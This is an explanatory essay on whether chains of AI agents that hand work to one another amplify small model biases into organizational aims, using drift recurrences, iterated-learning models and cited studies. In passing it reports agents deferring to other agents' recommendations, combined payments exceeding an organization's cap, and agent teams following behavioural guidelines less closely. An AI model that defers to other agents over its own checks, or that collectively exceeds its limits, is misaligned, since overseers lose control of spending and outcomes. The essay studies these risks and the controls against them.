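# Do Long Chains of AI Agents Turn Weak Dispositions into Organizational Aims?

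## What is a relay chain, and what is it said to amplify?

A relay chain is a line of AI agents in which each agent works mainly from what the previous one passed on. An agent is a language model (a program that answers text with text) with a role, instructions and usually tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, so that it can do part of a larger task. Developers have begun to run groups of agents organized like firms, with planners, specialists, reviewers and sometimes a chief executive. *Avalon-M1* (2026), for instance, presents a model that can work in organizations of up to nine agents, under an implicit CEO hierarchy, in episodes of more than five hours.

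Several researchers suspect that such groups have a weakness that no test of a single agent would find. A model may lean one way so slightly that nobody notices it in one piece of work. If each later agent builds on the previous agent's work and leans the same way, the lean might grow until the organization as a whole heads somewhere that none of its members strongly favours. Much of the disagreement is about what "grow" and "heads somewhere" mean, so these terms need careful definition.

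### How agents divide work and hand it on

A lead agent can split a job among subagents and merge their results, or a team of agents can take jobs from a shared queue and work side by side. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, describes five such arrangements, and its example of a security team shows work passing from one agent to the next. When an alert comes in, perhaps about a login from an unusual place, a triage agent classifies it by severity and type and sends it to a specialist, in this case an agent that analyses identities. The specialist can ask another agent to gather context. Its findings then go to a response agent, which decides what to do, perhaps to lock the account.

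Each of those transfers is a handoff, the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. The sequence is a relay chain if the response agent reads only the findings and never the alert, and only partly one if that agent also opens the original logs. Agents that never read each other's output do not form a chain, however many there are.

A handoff rarely carries everything. The limit on how much gets through is the bottleneck, and designers often want one. Subagents in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, return "distilled findings" so that the lead agent can keep to the main task. Anthropic acknowledges, however, that critical details often disappear after several handoffs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives an example. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a two-night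 trip to Sydney, staying near a conference venue. The chatbot sends a booking agent a summary that is accurate but has no departure city or fare class. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumption, that travellers are executives who leave from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

### A plan that grows

Suppose a company asks an organization of agents to plan a new customer website. The original brief puts the work at 100 days. One agent drafts a plan, the next works out the design, and others add testing, staffing, a schedule and a budget. Each rewrites the plan before passing it on, and each leans towards a slightly larger project. One adds a round of user interviews, and another adds a spare week. No single addition is unreasonable, but after enough handoffs the project is much bigger than the company asked for, and someone begins to suspect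 that the organization is pursuing its own growth.

The lean in this example is a disposition, a model's standing tendency to go one way when its instructions leave room. A disposition is weak if a single output barely shows it. If each agent adds two days on average, but its estimates vary by ten days either way between runs, someone reading a single plan would miss the two days. Those two days are the per-step bias, the average shift in one direction that a single handoff adds. Accumulation means that these shifts add up along the chain.

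How much deviation builds up depends on how much of it later agents keep. Retention, written s, is the share of an inherited deviation that survives one handoff. If a plan arrives 10 days over the brief and s is 0.8, it leaves with 8 of those days plus any the new agent adds. When s is 1, agents keep all the days they inherit, and when s is 0, each agent in effect starts again from the brief.

A chain's outputs may also settle. If plans that start at 60 days and plans that start at 200 both end up near 150, then 150 days is an attractor, a state towards which outputs move from many different starting points. A prior, by contrast, is what a single learner favours before it has seen any evidence. If you ask a planning agent how long a website takes without giving it a brief, its answer is a fair guess at its prior. Older research on iterated learning treats attraction as convergence towards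 the learners' priors. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) deliberately separates the two concepts. It defines an attractor only as the resting point of the repeated process, so it need not assume that language models have priors in the way that people do.

This affects how to describe what a chain has done when it arrives at 150 days. If each agent would have proposed 150 days on its own, and moved the plan by only two days because it stayed close to the draft it was given, then the chain has revealed a strong preference that a single output had hidden. A chain amplifies a tendency when its output shows that tendency more strongly than the members hold it, as when every agent would have stopped at 110 days on its own but together they reach 150. The finished plan could be word for word the same in both cases.

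### The argument in five premises

Fully spelled out, the argument that a chain of weakly biased agents becomes an organization with an aim needs all of the following.

1. The agents share a small lean in one direction.
2. Each works from the previous agent's output.
3. The leans do not cancel.
4. Nothing restores the original.
5. The accumulated lean governs what the organization does across tasks.

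A shared lean is most plausible where one model fills many roles, which Reid and colleagues call model monoculture. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running on the same model started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". This shared naming habit does not show that the agents would share a lean on the size of projects. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, put forced-choice questions to 18 models from six developers. The developers ranked in much the same order across 14 measures of defective response, several of them kinds of flattery or undue deference. Their order was not consistent on questions about contested matters, such as how to judge economic inequality. Models from the same developer also differed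 from one another about as much as the developers did. An organization that buys all its agents from one company therefore has some reason to expect shared failings, but less to expect a shared direction.

Premise 2, that each agent works from the last one's output, holds to varying degrees. In the four-agent chains in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026), every agent receives the original question along with its predecessors' reasoning. Many real systems work similarly.

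A lean is less likely than an ordinary mistake to cancel out. If one planner overestimates by ten days and the next underestimates by ten, the errors offset each other. But if the estimate grows by two days at every handoff, nothing offsets the increase unless the organization also contains an agent with the opposite lean, such as a cost-cutter.

A plan can come back towards its brief in two ways, through grounding and through verification. Grounding is information from outside the chain, such as the brief itself, data or test results, that corrects the work, as when a planner looks up how long the last website took. Verification is a check that accepts, rejects or selects an agent's output before it goes further, as when a reviewer sends back any plan over 110 days. Because work can return to its source partway, the number of agents is a poor measure of a chain's length. A better measure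 is the effective chain length, the number of handoffs since someone last brought the work back to its source or to a human decision. A chain of twelve handoffs with a return to the brief after every fourth has an effective length of no more than four.

A second agent that can read the source does not necessarily correct the first. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one agent play the area chair of a scientific conference, who recommends whether to accept a paper, and another play the program chair, who decides. The researchers arranged the reviews so that most of them argued, vaguely, against the paper's real outcome. The program chair could read the paper and the reviews, but under basic instructions it still matched the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. Some of that agreement may be deference, and some may come from the two agents reading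 the same file in the same way.

### From a drifted output to an aim

The first four premises describe what happens to a piece of work as it moves along the chain. If they are true, the company ends up with a drifted output, an oversized plan for a website. It doesn't yet follow that the organization will behave in any particular way when it next has to choose suppliers, or when someone caps the budget. Those conclusions also require premise 5, a claim about the organization itself, which is that the accumulated lean governs what it does across tasks.

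A relay chain can have three different outcomes. It may simply degrade its content, so that details vanish or change their meaning in no particular direction. It may shift the content in one direction. Or the organization may have an aim, meaning an outcome that it moves towards across different tasks and returns to when something blocks one route.

Degrading and leaning are sometimes hard to tell apart. In another test, Xie and colleagues had agents write a parliamentary committee's report from witness evidence. Under basic instructions, 47% of the witness claims that the agents cited had lost both of the caveats the witness had attached. (Human annotators disagreed widely about what counted as a loss, so the figure is rough.) Losing a caveat removes detail, but it also makes the claim sound more certain than it was. Bottlenecks can therefore produce a lean on a subject even when no one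 had one.

The distinction between a lean and an aim matters most to the argument, and some organizational failures don't amount to an aim. *EAIR* (2026), a study of agents in simulated businesses, reports that agents each stayed within their own payment limits while their combined payments exceeded the organization's cap. This is an organizational failure, but it is no evidence of a direction the organization would keep to in other situations.

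A first test of whether the website planners' organization aims at growth would be to give it different tasks, such as hiring, setting budgets and choosing which projects to accept. If growth is its aim, its decisions should tend to enlarge the organization in all of these tasks, whereas planners who merely pad schedules will continue to do only that.

The next step is to replace the members with agents that lack the old model's disposition, since fresh copies of that model would bring it with them. The organization keeps its records, templates and role definitions. If the organization continues to grow, the tendency to grow has settled in something that outlasts the members. If growth stops, the tendency was only the combined effect of the planners who were replaced.

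The final test is to block the direct route to growth. If headcount is frozen, an organization that aims at growth should find another way to grow, such as hiring contractors or taking on more projects. Growth by these other means is evidence of an aim only if it is faster than before the freeze, because agents that lean towards "slightly more" of everything were already padding the contractors' budget and will continue to do so.

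An organization can pass this test without wanting anything in the human sense. Reid and colleagues use terms such as "planning" and "pursuing objectives" to describe patterns of behaviour in agents and the effects of those patterns, and "aim" has the same kind of meaning here.

### Who makes the argument, and what others reply

Perez and colleagues gave an early and clear statement of the worry that small biases, "negligible at the single output level", could grow when models work repeatedly on each other's output. They found drift when they passed texts down chains of 50 steps, as in the children's game of telephone. Their claim concerns properties of texts, such as toxicity and length, not the aims of organizations.

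Li, Gao and Wang make the strongest claim about systems of agents, which is that structured workflows act as echo chambers and turn minor biases into "systemic polarization" even when each agent looks neutral alone. They report that judgements grew more lopsided along a chain of a Judger, an Analyst, a Reflector and a Summarizer. Their argument departs from the five premises in two ways. First, they speak of amplification whenever later agents show more bias on average than earlier ones, a definition that also covers accumulation and revealing. Second, the process they describe often begins with a chance fluctuation in an early agent's answer, which later agents mistake for a signal and reinforce. This can happen even if the agents share no lean on the question, as long as they share a readiness to go along with earlier agents. Li and colleagues leave it to future work whether other failures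 of such systems spread by the same mechanism.

Most other statements are more tentative. Anthropic writes that harmless quirks in single agents "might compound into unwanted global outcomes". Xie and colleagues write that a bias in a hierarchy "can compound as it flows upward", but their experiments test only one step. Bosnjakovic presents compounding across layers as a hypothesis based on other people's results, and did not test it. *Group size effects and collective misalignment* (2025) gives firmer evidence that interaction among models in a simple coordination game can amplify individual biases, introduce new ones or override what the models prefer. However, those models interacted in groups, not chains. An account from City St George's, University of London, adds that the bias is a mismatch between individual and group preferences within the game, not a departure from human values.

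*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) provides the nearest evidence on premise 5, the step to what an organization does across tasks. It reports that, over 12 tasks, teams of agents did better on business goals but followed behavioural guidelines less closely than the same model working alone.

Critics have three main replies. First, agents doing real work regularly encounter outside information such as briefs, data and test results, and Reid and colleagues include periodic "external re-grounding" among their controls for drift. Second, agents' work can be checked. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues that the right structure can produce reliable collective behaviour from unreliable members, and notes that human organizations do not assume that every individual shares the collective's goals. Third, real chains are short. Reid and colleagues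 consulted insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and startups in 2026 and found that few organizations were deliberately connecting agents into larger systems. In the tightly controlled services where one agent did pass a customer's query to another, it usually passed on the entire original context too.

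## How do small biases add up from one handoff to the next?

How far the website plan drifts depends on how much each agent adds, but even more on how much of the earlier additions the next agent leaves standing. A recurrence, an equation that works out each value from the one before, makes this exact. Let x be the number of days by which the plan exceeds its 100-day brief. It starts at 0, and at each handoff it changes as follows:

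x(n+1) = s·x(n) + b + noise

Here x(n) is the deviation after n handoffs, s is retention (the share of the inherited deviation that an agent keeps), and b is the per-step bias. The noise is random variation that averages to zero over many runs. The equation assumes that s and b are the same for every agent. No real organization is that uniform, but even this simple version distinguishes cases that people tend to confuse.

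### Three values of retention

The table shows the number of days over the brief if each agent adds one day (b = 1). We ignore the noise for now.

| Handoffs | s = 0.9 | s = 1 | s = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 25 | 9.3 | 25 | 98 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 50 | 1,164 |

When s is 1, the deviation after n handoffs is n times b. When s is 0.9 and b is one day, growth slows and the plan approaches 10 days over but never passes it, because an agent that receives a plan 10 days over trims one day and adds one of its own. In general the ceiling is b/(1−s), which is very sensitive to s. If agents keep 99% of an inherited deviation instead of 90%, the ceiling rises from 10 days to 100. A chain of 50 handoffs would then reach about 39 days, which is hard to distinguish from the 50 days it would reach with no ceiling.

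When s is 1.1, each agent enlarges the deviation it inherits. An ordinary habit could cause this, such as adding a 10% contingency to the whole plan. That habit also makes b equal to 10, because the first agent adds 10% to the brief's 100 days, and the plan reaches 259 days after ten handoffs. A deviation grows from being passed on only when s is above 1. In the other two columns, one agent's extra day stays a day or shrinks, so the total accumulates only because more agents add to it.

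Growth of the third kind must eventually stop, at the latest when the budget runs out or someone rejects the plan as absurd. Retention may also change as the distortion grows. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) simulated a superior and a subordinate who pass requests and answers back and forth with small random errors. As long as the quality of the answers fell in proportion to the quality of the requests, control varied but did not collapse. The researchers thought this unrealistic, so they raised an exponent in the model from 1 to 1.2, which made bad requests produce disproportionately bad answers. Control then collapsed suddenly and permanently in eight of ten runs of 100 decision periods. They acknowledge that the model "does not prove anything", and they were looking for a version that would collapse.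 Still, it shows that a small change can be enough to destabilize a stable chain.

### When the lean overtakes the noise

A one-day bias can't be seen in a single plan if estimates typically vary by five days. Let the random error at one handoff have a typical size (standard deviation) of σ. When s is 1, the bias after n handoffs is n·b, but the total random error is typically only σ·√n because the errors partly offset each other. The two are equal when n = (σ/b)². With σ = 5 days and b = 1 day, that takes 25 handoffs, when both are 25 days. After 100 handoffs, the bias is 100 days and the typical random error is 50.

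This is the best mathematical case for the worry about relay chains, because a bias that no reader could detect in one draft comes to dominate the final one. But it relies heavily on s being 1. Agents that lose part of the inherited bias also lose part of the inherited noise, so the noise has a ceiling too, at σ/√(1−s²). With s = 0.9, that ceiling is about 11.5 days, compared with 10 for the bias. The bias in such a chain never exceeds the noise, however long the chain gets. With these values of σ and b, the bias can overtake the noise only if agents keep more than about 92% of what they inherit.

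Even without building a chain, a tester can detect a lean that is hidden in one output. If the tester gives the same agent the same brief 100 times and averages the answers, the random error in the average falls to half a day, and the one-day lean stands out.

### Leans that cancel and leans that do not

If some agents lean one way and an equal number lean the other way by the same amount, their leans cancel completely when s is 1. When s is below 1, the order matters because later agents partly undo earlier agents' changes. With s at 0.9, five agents that each add a day followed by five that each cut one leave the plan 1.7 days under the brief, while the reverse order leaves it 1.7 days over. A company that wants a cost-cutter to offset its planners should therefore consider where in the chain to put it.

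Biases that vary randomly from agent to agent, with no overall direction, add up to a total that grows with the square root of n. A bias that all the agents share grows with n. Adding agents doesn't dilute a shared bias when they work in parallel and their answers are averaged, either. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) describes this for teams making rough numerical estimates. If one model's answers to a question are off by b on average, the team's average is also off by b, however large the team. If the agents' random errors each have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of the average never falls below ρσ². The study put the correlation of errors in such estimates at between 0.70 and 0.95.

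Correlated errors do more harm in a relay chain than in an average because they add up from one handoff to the next. Over ten handoffs with σ = 5 and s = 1, independent errors typically total about 16 days. Errors correlated at 0.7 typically total about 43 days, even with no bias in the model.

Buying agents from several companies may help less than expected, because different companies' models often make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. It gives a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one large collection of test results and 60% in another, which is at least about double the baseline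 rates. More accurate models agreed more often, so better models will not necessarily make more independent mistakes.

These correlations don't by themselves show a standing lean, because two models can overshoot together on one question and undershoot together on the next. A chain built from such models would drift a long way on any single project, but in a different direction each time. The organization would seem to have an aim only if the errors also pointed the same way across tasks. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports something closer to this in a narrow field. Its models made trading calls without communicating, and their shared error was a lean towards expecting prices to rise.

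### Pulling the plan back towards its brief

An agent that looks at the brief again can undo part of the drift. Let g be the weight it gives to the brief, so that it closes a share g of the gap between the plan and the brief before passing the plan on. Without noise, the recurrence becomes

x(n+1) = (1−g)·(s·x(n) + b)

and its ceiling is (1−g)·b / (1 − (1−g)·s). With s = 1 and b = 1, a weight of 0.1 turns a deviation that would grow forever into one that stops at 9 days. A weight of 0.5 stops it at 1 day. Even chains that enlarge what they inherit can settle. With s = 1.1, any weight above about 0.09 is enough, although at 0.1 the ceiling is still 90 days, and at 0.5 it drops to 1.1.

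A modest amount of grounding therefore gives most of the benefit, if it happens at every step. If the agents keep everything they inherit between returns, going back to the complete brief at intervals caps the deviation at b times the effective chain length. With a return after every fourth handoff, the plan runs at most 4 days over.

The equation assumes that agents read the brief correctly. Suppose they share a habit of reading "100 days" as a minimum and treat 103 as the real target. With g at 0.1, the ceiling rises from 9 days over to 12, and even agents that copied their reading of the brief exactly would be 3 days over. Grounding can remove the drift that comes from copying, but not a shared bias in how agents read the brief. The value of g, which sets how strongly real agents are pulled back toward the brief, has to be measured by experiment.

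In 1980 the economists Marris and Mueller wrote an equation of this form for messages passing between the levels of a firm, and proposed that effective monitoring could keep the factor on the inherited message below one. In their model, firms could then grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that no copy can be more faithful than its original. Their objection holds if the monitor sees only the latest copy, but a monitor who can go back to the original message can repair a bad copy. In the equation, g represents this repair.

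### Estimating retention from real chains

The ceiling in these equations is what the telephone-game experiments call an attractor. Perez and colleagues estimate it by comparing texts before and after a chain of 50 steps. For each property, such as length, they fit a straight line:

final value = I + s·initial value

If the line's slope s lies between −1 and 1, repeatedly feeding the final texts into another such chain would bring them closer and closer to a resting point at I/(1−s), which is the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1−s. A strength of 1 means that the starting text makes no difference to where the chain ends, and a strength of 0 means no attraction.

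Suppose plans for the website that start at 60 days finish at 132, and plans that start at 200 finish at 160. The slope is 28/140, or 0.2, and the intercept I is 120. The attractor is 120/(1 − 0.2) = 150 days, with a strength of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

The strength s describes the whole chain, whereas retention describes one handoff. If every handoff works in the same way, retention is the fiftieth root of the slope, about 0.97 in this example. Even with a strength of 0.8, each agent closes only about 3% of the gap to 150 days, so the first agent to receive the 100-day brief would add about a day and a half.

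Perez and colleagues found a slope that implies convergence in every combination of model, task and text property they tried. They also estimated the resting points from the first ten steps alone and judged by eye that these matched the texts at step 50. This is some evidence against runaway growth, but two of their four measures, toxicity and positivity, run on fixed scales and could not have grown without limit. With two of the models, positivity ended up clustered around two separate values, and a single line fitted through both clusters may put the resting point between them, where few texts finish. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when models always picked the most likely next word, repeated rephrasing soon led to either one fixed sentence or a short cycle of near-paraphrases, which has no resting point.

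In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) fitted a recurrence to model how drift changes from one turn to the next. They had models repeatedly rewrite a passage under fixed rules over eight turns, while the user's requests increasingly conflicted with those rules. At each turn, they measured how far each model's next-word predictions diverged from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. The divergence levelled off, and they conclude that a restoring force limits drift.

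Converted into retention, their estimates are about −0.05 for the larger of two Llama models and −0.43 for the smaller. A value near zero means that divergence at one turn barely predicts divergence at the next, as would also happen with random fluctuation around a constant level. So the larger model shows a stable level, but hardly any sign of drift that built up and was then pulled back. Eight turns are few for such a fit. With reminders of the task, the smaller model's estimated retention was −1.44, which would produce ever wider swings back and forth instead of settling. Their measure also captures the size of the divergence but not its direction, and the models could see the original rules throughout the conversation. A relay chain in which each agent sees only the last draft could have much higher retention.

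### Losing an intention without gaining another

Economists have an older model of what happens to instructions in a long chain of command. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, asked why firms do not grow indefinitely. He defined control as the fraction α of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If α is the same between every two levels, the control that the top has over the bottom of a firm with n levels is

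A = α^(n−1)

When α is 0.9, the owner of a three-level firm gets 81% of what they intended. That share falls to 59% with six levels and 35% with eleven levels (ten handoffs).

In *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a survey of this literature, Mookherjee (2009) explains how the loss of intention between levels limits a firm's size. If each manager can oversee five people, a new level multiplies the number of production workers by five but output by only 4.5, because a tenth of the intention is lost in the added handoff. The firm also has to pay more managers, and pays them more at each step up. Beyond some number of levels, adding another costs more than it brings in.

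The drift recurrence also multiplies by 0.9 at each handoff, but there 0.9 is the share of an inherited *deviation* that the agents retain, so forgetting brings the plan closer to the brief. In Williamson's firm, each level retains nine tenths of the original *intention*, and forgetting takes the work further from it. His formula also has no counterpart to b, so the 65% that goes missing over ten handoffs is lost output, and the firm gets worse at doing what its owner wants without getting better at anything else.

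Real transmission rarely follows this formula exactly. Williamson drew on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments with chains of people. In one, eighteen people in turn redrew a picture of an owl, each working from the previous drawing. By the last drawing the owl was lost, as the formula would predict, but a recognizable cat had replaced it. If every manager fills in the missing tenth of an instruction in the same way, the firm has both the loss Williamson described and a bias added at each step.

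*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) gives a similar model of loss for chains of AI agents. Each piece of work is either sound or corrupted, and each agent may introduce a new error or catch one it inherits. If each agent corrupts 5% of the work it receives and catches nothing, 40% is corrupted after ten handoffs, 92% after fifty, and eventually all of it. If agents catch half of the errors they inherit, the corrupted share settles at just under 10%. The model has been run only on simulated data. It too leaves out the direction of errors, so a plan that is 60 days too long and one that has lost its budget page both count as corrupted.

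Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, objected that Williamson had treated the loss at each level as given, when it depends on how supervision works. In their model, employees work because a supervisor may catch them shirking and dock their pay. If they can't tell when someone is watching, the threat works all the time, and an arrangement that is profitable enough with one layer of supervision can be copied at every further layer, so nothing limits the height of the hierarchy. If they can tell, they work only while someone is watching. Every hour of work then needs an hour of supervision, all the way up to the owner, whose limited time restricts the firm's size.

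Economists disagree about this result. Mookherjee reports that it holds in several more realistic variations, while van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn maintain that a 1981 paper by Camacho and White refuted it mathematically. The two models also deal with different kinds of loss. Calvo and Wellisz explain why people might not try hard enough, whereas Williamson's loss occurs even when everyone shares the owner's goals and does their best. The chatbot that left the departure city out of its summary was working, so random checks for shirking would not have caught the mistake. A supervisor would have noticed the missing city only by reading the customer's original message.

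## Can a chain express a bias more strongly than its members hold it?

The drift recurrence takes retention and per-step bias as given. Research on the evolution of language derives them from what the members of a chain believe and how they choose based on those beliefs. A small difference in how they choose determines whether the chain reproduces a slight preference or turns it into a near-certainty.

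### Learning from the previous learner

*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) defines iterated learning as acquiring a behaviour by observing someone who acquired it in the same way. For example, children learn to speak from parents who learned from their own parents. Each learner sees a limited amount of data and infers a hypothesis that would explain it, which for a child is a grammar. The learner then produces new data from that hypothesis, and the next learner sees only that data.

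A relay chain can work like this too. Suppose the company's new website could have either a custom design or a ready-made template, and the brief calls for a template. Each agent reads a short note from the previous agent, decides which option the company wants, and writes a note for the next agent. The notes are 90% accurate, so an agent that has decided on a template writes a note that points to a template nine times out of ten, and otherwise words it so badly that it points to a custom design. Each agent's prior, meaning its belief before reading any note, is that the company is 60% likely to want a custom design.

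Bayes' rule gives the belief an agent should hold after reading the note:

P(h|d) = P(d|h)·P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a hypothesis (the company wants a custom design) and d is the data (the note). P(h) is the prior, P(d|h) is the chance of that note if the hypothesis is true, and P(d) is the overall chance of that note. If the note points to a template, P(h) × P(d|h) is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for a custom design and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for a template. These add up to P(d) = 0.42, so the agent's belief in a custom design falls from 60% to 0.06/0.42, or 14%. A note that points to a custom design would instead raise it to 93%.

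Because each agent sees only the latest note, its decision depends on the previous agent's decision and on nothing earlier. The influence of the starting point usually fades as the chain gets longer, and the share of agents that choose a custom design settles at a fixed level. The long-run shares of the possible decisions are called the stationary distribution.

### Samplers and pickers

An agent that is 14% confident in a custom design must still choose between it and the template. A sampler chooses each option with a probability equal to its confidence in that option, so it would choose the custom design 14% of the time. A picker always chooses the option it considers likelier, which here is the template.

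Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of samplers with the same prior settles at that prior, so the chain does not amplify their bias. In the website chain, samplers switch from template to custom design at 22% of handoffs and from custom design to template at 15%. The two flows balance when 60% of agents choose the custom design. If the notes are only 55% accurate, the long-run share is still 60%, but the chain reaches it sooner. One handoff after the brief, 59% of samplers with these notes would already choose a custom design, compared with 22% with good notes.

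Pickers, by contrast, follow the note when its accuracy is above their prior and follow their own preference when it is below. With notes that are 90% accurate, they always follow the note. Errors are equally common in both directions, so the chain settles at 50%, with no trace of the agents' preference. With notes that are 55% accurate, a note that points to a template lowers an agent's belief in the custom design only from 60% to 55%, so every picker chooses the custom design regardless of the note. Even a tiny preference can determine every choice if the notes are poor enough. With a prior of 52% and notes that are 51% accurate, all the pickers choose the custom design.

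That outcome can occur without a chain, because the first picker already ignores its note. The bias builds up gradually if each agent writes two independent notes, each 90% accurate. The next picker follows the notes when they agree. When they disagree, they cancel out and the picker follows its prior, which favours the custom design. An agent that wants a template is therefore followed by one that wants a custom design whenever at least one note is wrong, which happens 19% of the time. The opposite switch requires both notes to be wrong, which happens 1% of the time. Starting from the brief, the chance of a custom design is 19% after one handoff, 64% after five and 85% after ten, and it levels off at 95%.

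The prior only breaks ties, so a prior of 51% or 98% would give the same 95%. The result is also fragile, because with three notes there is always a majority and the pickers return to 50%.

### Why a tight bottleneck favours the default

A richer model shows the same effect without relying on ties between two notes. In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths modeled languages with four meanings, each expressed in one of four forms, somewhat like verbs that can follow one of four patterns. Of the 256 possible languages, four are completely regular, meaning that every meaning takes the same form. The learners had a weak preference for regularity. Their prior made each regular language about 1.7 times as likely as each language in which every meaning takes a different form, and it gave the four regular languages a combined probability of about 2%.

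Samplers would speak one of the four regular languages about 2% of the time. The researchers calculated that pickers would do so 58% of the time in the long run if each learner heard ten examples, 5% of them wrong. With six examples the figure rose to 70%, and with three, to 84%. Kirby reports that in the version he, Dowman and Griffiths published in 2007, the preference had to exist but its strength did not affect the outcome, even when it was vanishingly small.

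This happens because learners have to guess how to express meanings they have not heard. An irregular form survives only if the next learner hears it, whereas a regular pattern can survive on a single example because the learner extends it to everything else. With fewer examples, the learner has more forms to guess, and a picker always guesses in the direction it favours. Dowman and colleagues also varied how often each meaning came up and found that irregular forms persisted mainly for the common ones. Similarly, the ten most common English verbs are all irregular in the past tense.

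The booking agent that bought a business-class ticket filled a gap in this way. A longer chain of such agents would tend to keep whatever the notes repeat and replace the rest with defaults.

### What one agent would do without a note

A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses its next word. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its own probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between those probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 squares and rescales them, so a 60:40 preference becomes 69:31. At 0, the model always picks the most probable word.

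The table gives the long-run share of custom designs if temperature affects only the agents' decisions and the accuracy of their notes stays fixed. The last column shows what a single agent would choose without any note.

| Temperature | One note, 90% accurate | One note, 55% accurate | Two notes, 90% accurate | No note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (samplers) | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 69% | 67% | 69% |
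| 0 (pickers) | 50% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Several of these chains amplify the agents' 60% belief, but none goes beyond what one agent would do by itself. A picker that is 60% confident in a custom design chooses one every time if nobody tells it anything. So whether the chain has amplified a weak disposition or revealed a strong one depends on whether "disposition" means the agent's belief or its choices.

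A tester can anticipate the bias of a chain of pickers by asking one agent to choose with little or no guidance, at the temperature it will use in deployment. Tests that use only clear notes can miss the bias, because agents nearly always follow such notes.

A tester can also estimate a model's prior beliefs directly from the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer, as Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) did in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*. In one experiment they gave small models from Google and Meta random strings of letters and asked how many places in the alphabet a cipher had shifted them. The strings contained no evidence for any answer, yet the models consistently favoured some shifts over others, and which shifts they favoured differed from model to model. The method treats a model as if it had a prior, without assuming that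 it really reasons by Bayes' rule.

### Are language models samplers or pickers?

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) assumed in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* that GPT-4 was a sampler. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps at a temperature of 1. In one task, GPT-4 saw how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. A program then simulated ten flips of a coin with the predicted proportion of heads and showed GPT-4 the result. The chains drifted towards coins that nearly always land the same way. Since human chains had done much the same, they concluded that GPT-4 and people had similar priors.

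They tested the recovered priors on a different task, judging how strongly one thing causes another. If GPT-4 used the recovered prior, that prior should predict its judgements on this task better than a flat prior, which treats every strength as equally likely. For causes that produce an effect, the typical error was 0.19 with the recovered prior and 0.21 with the flat one. For causes that prevent an effect, the recovered prior did slightly worse, at 0.27 compared with 0.26. The recovered prior correlated better with the judgements in both cases, but overall these results support the assumption only weakly.

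Cui and Yu (2025) offered another explanation for the coin results in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* Suppose a model has no preference and copies the proportion it sees, predicting 70 heads in 100 after seeing 7 in 10. The simulated flips then push the proportion up and down at random until they give ten heads or ten tails, and from then on the model predicts only that side. Copying and chance alone produce what looks like a belief in extremely biased coins, which Cui and Yu call a "false prior".

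Starting chains from different numbers of heads can distinguish the two explanations. A chain of copiers should end at all heads more often if it starts with more heads, whereas the results from a chain of samplers should not depend on the start. In this test, GPT-4o-mini behaved like a copier, even at a temperature of 1. Two Claude models and a Llama model each reached the same distribution from every start, and none of the three favoured the extremes. When the task was to predict how long a man of a given age would live, the starting point stopped mattering for all six models, so the same model can evidently behave differently on different tasks.

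The result for GPT-4o, whose chains consistently ended at all heads, is the most relevant to organizations of agents. Cui and Yu found that the model behaved much like a copier, except that it avoided predicting zero heads. A chain could therefore escape from all tails but not from all heads, where it eventually got stuck. They attribute this to the repeated prompting, not to a belief that coins always land heads. This is a small but real case of amplification in a language model, because a quirk that affects only a rare situation, and that hardly any single answer would show, determined where the whole chain ended.

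However, their test can't show whether the other models are samplers. It identifies models that merely copy, but it can't distinguish samplers from pickers, because the website pickers with two notes also reach 95% from any starting point. Telling the two apart would require giving a model the same ambiguous evidence many times and checking whether its answers vary in proportion to its confidence. All six models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

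A low temperature does not guarantee picking either. Temperature acts on individual words, and a model that reasons at length makes thousands of small random choices before it reaches one decision. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* reports that repeated rephrasing can narrow or widen the variety of sentences, depending partly on the temperature and the starting sentence.

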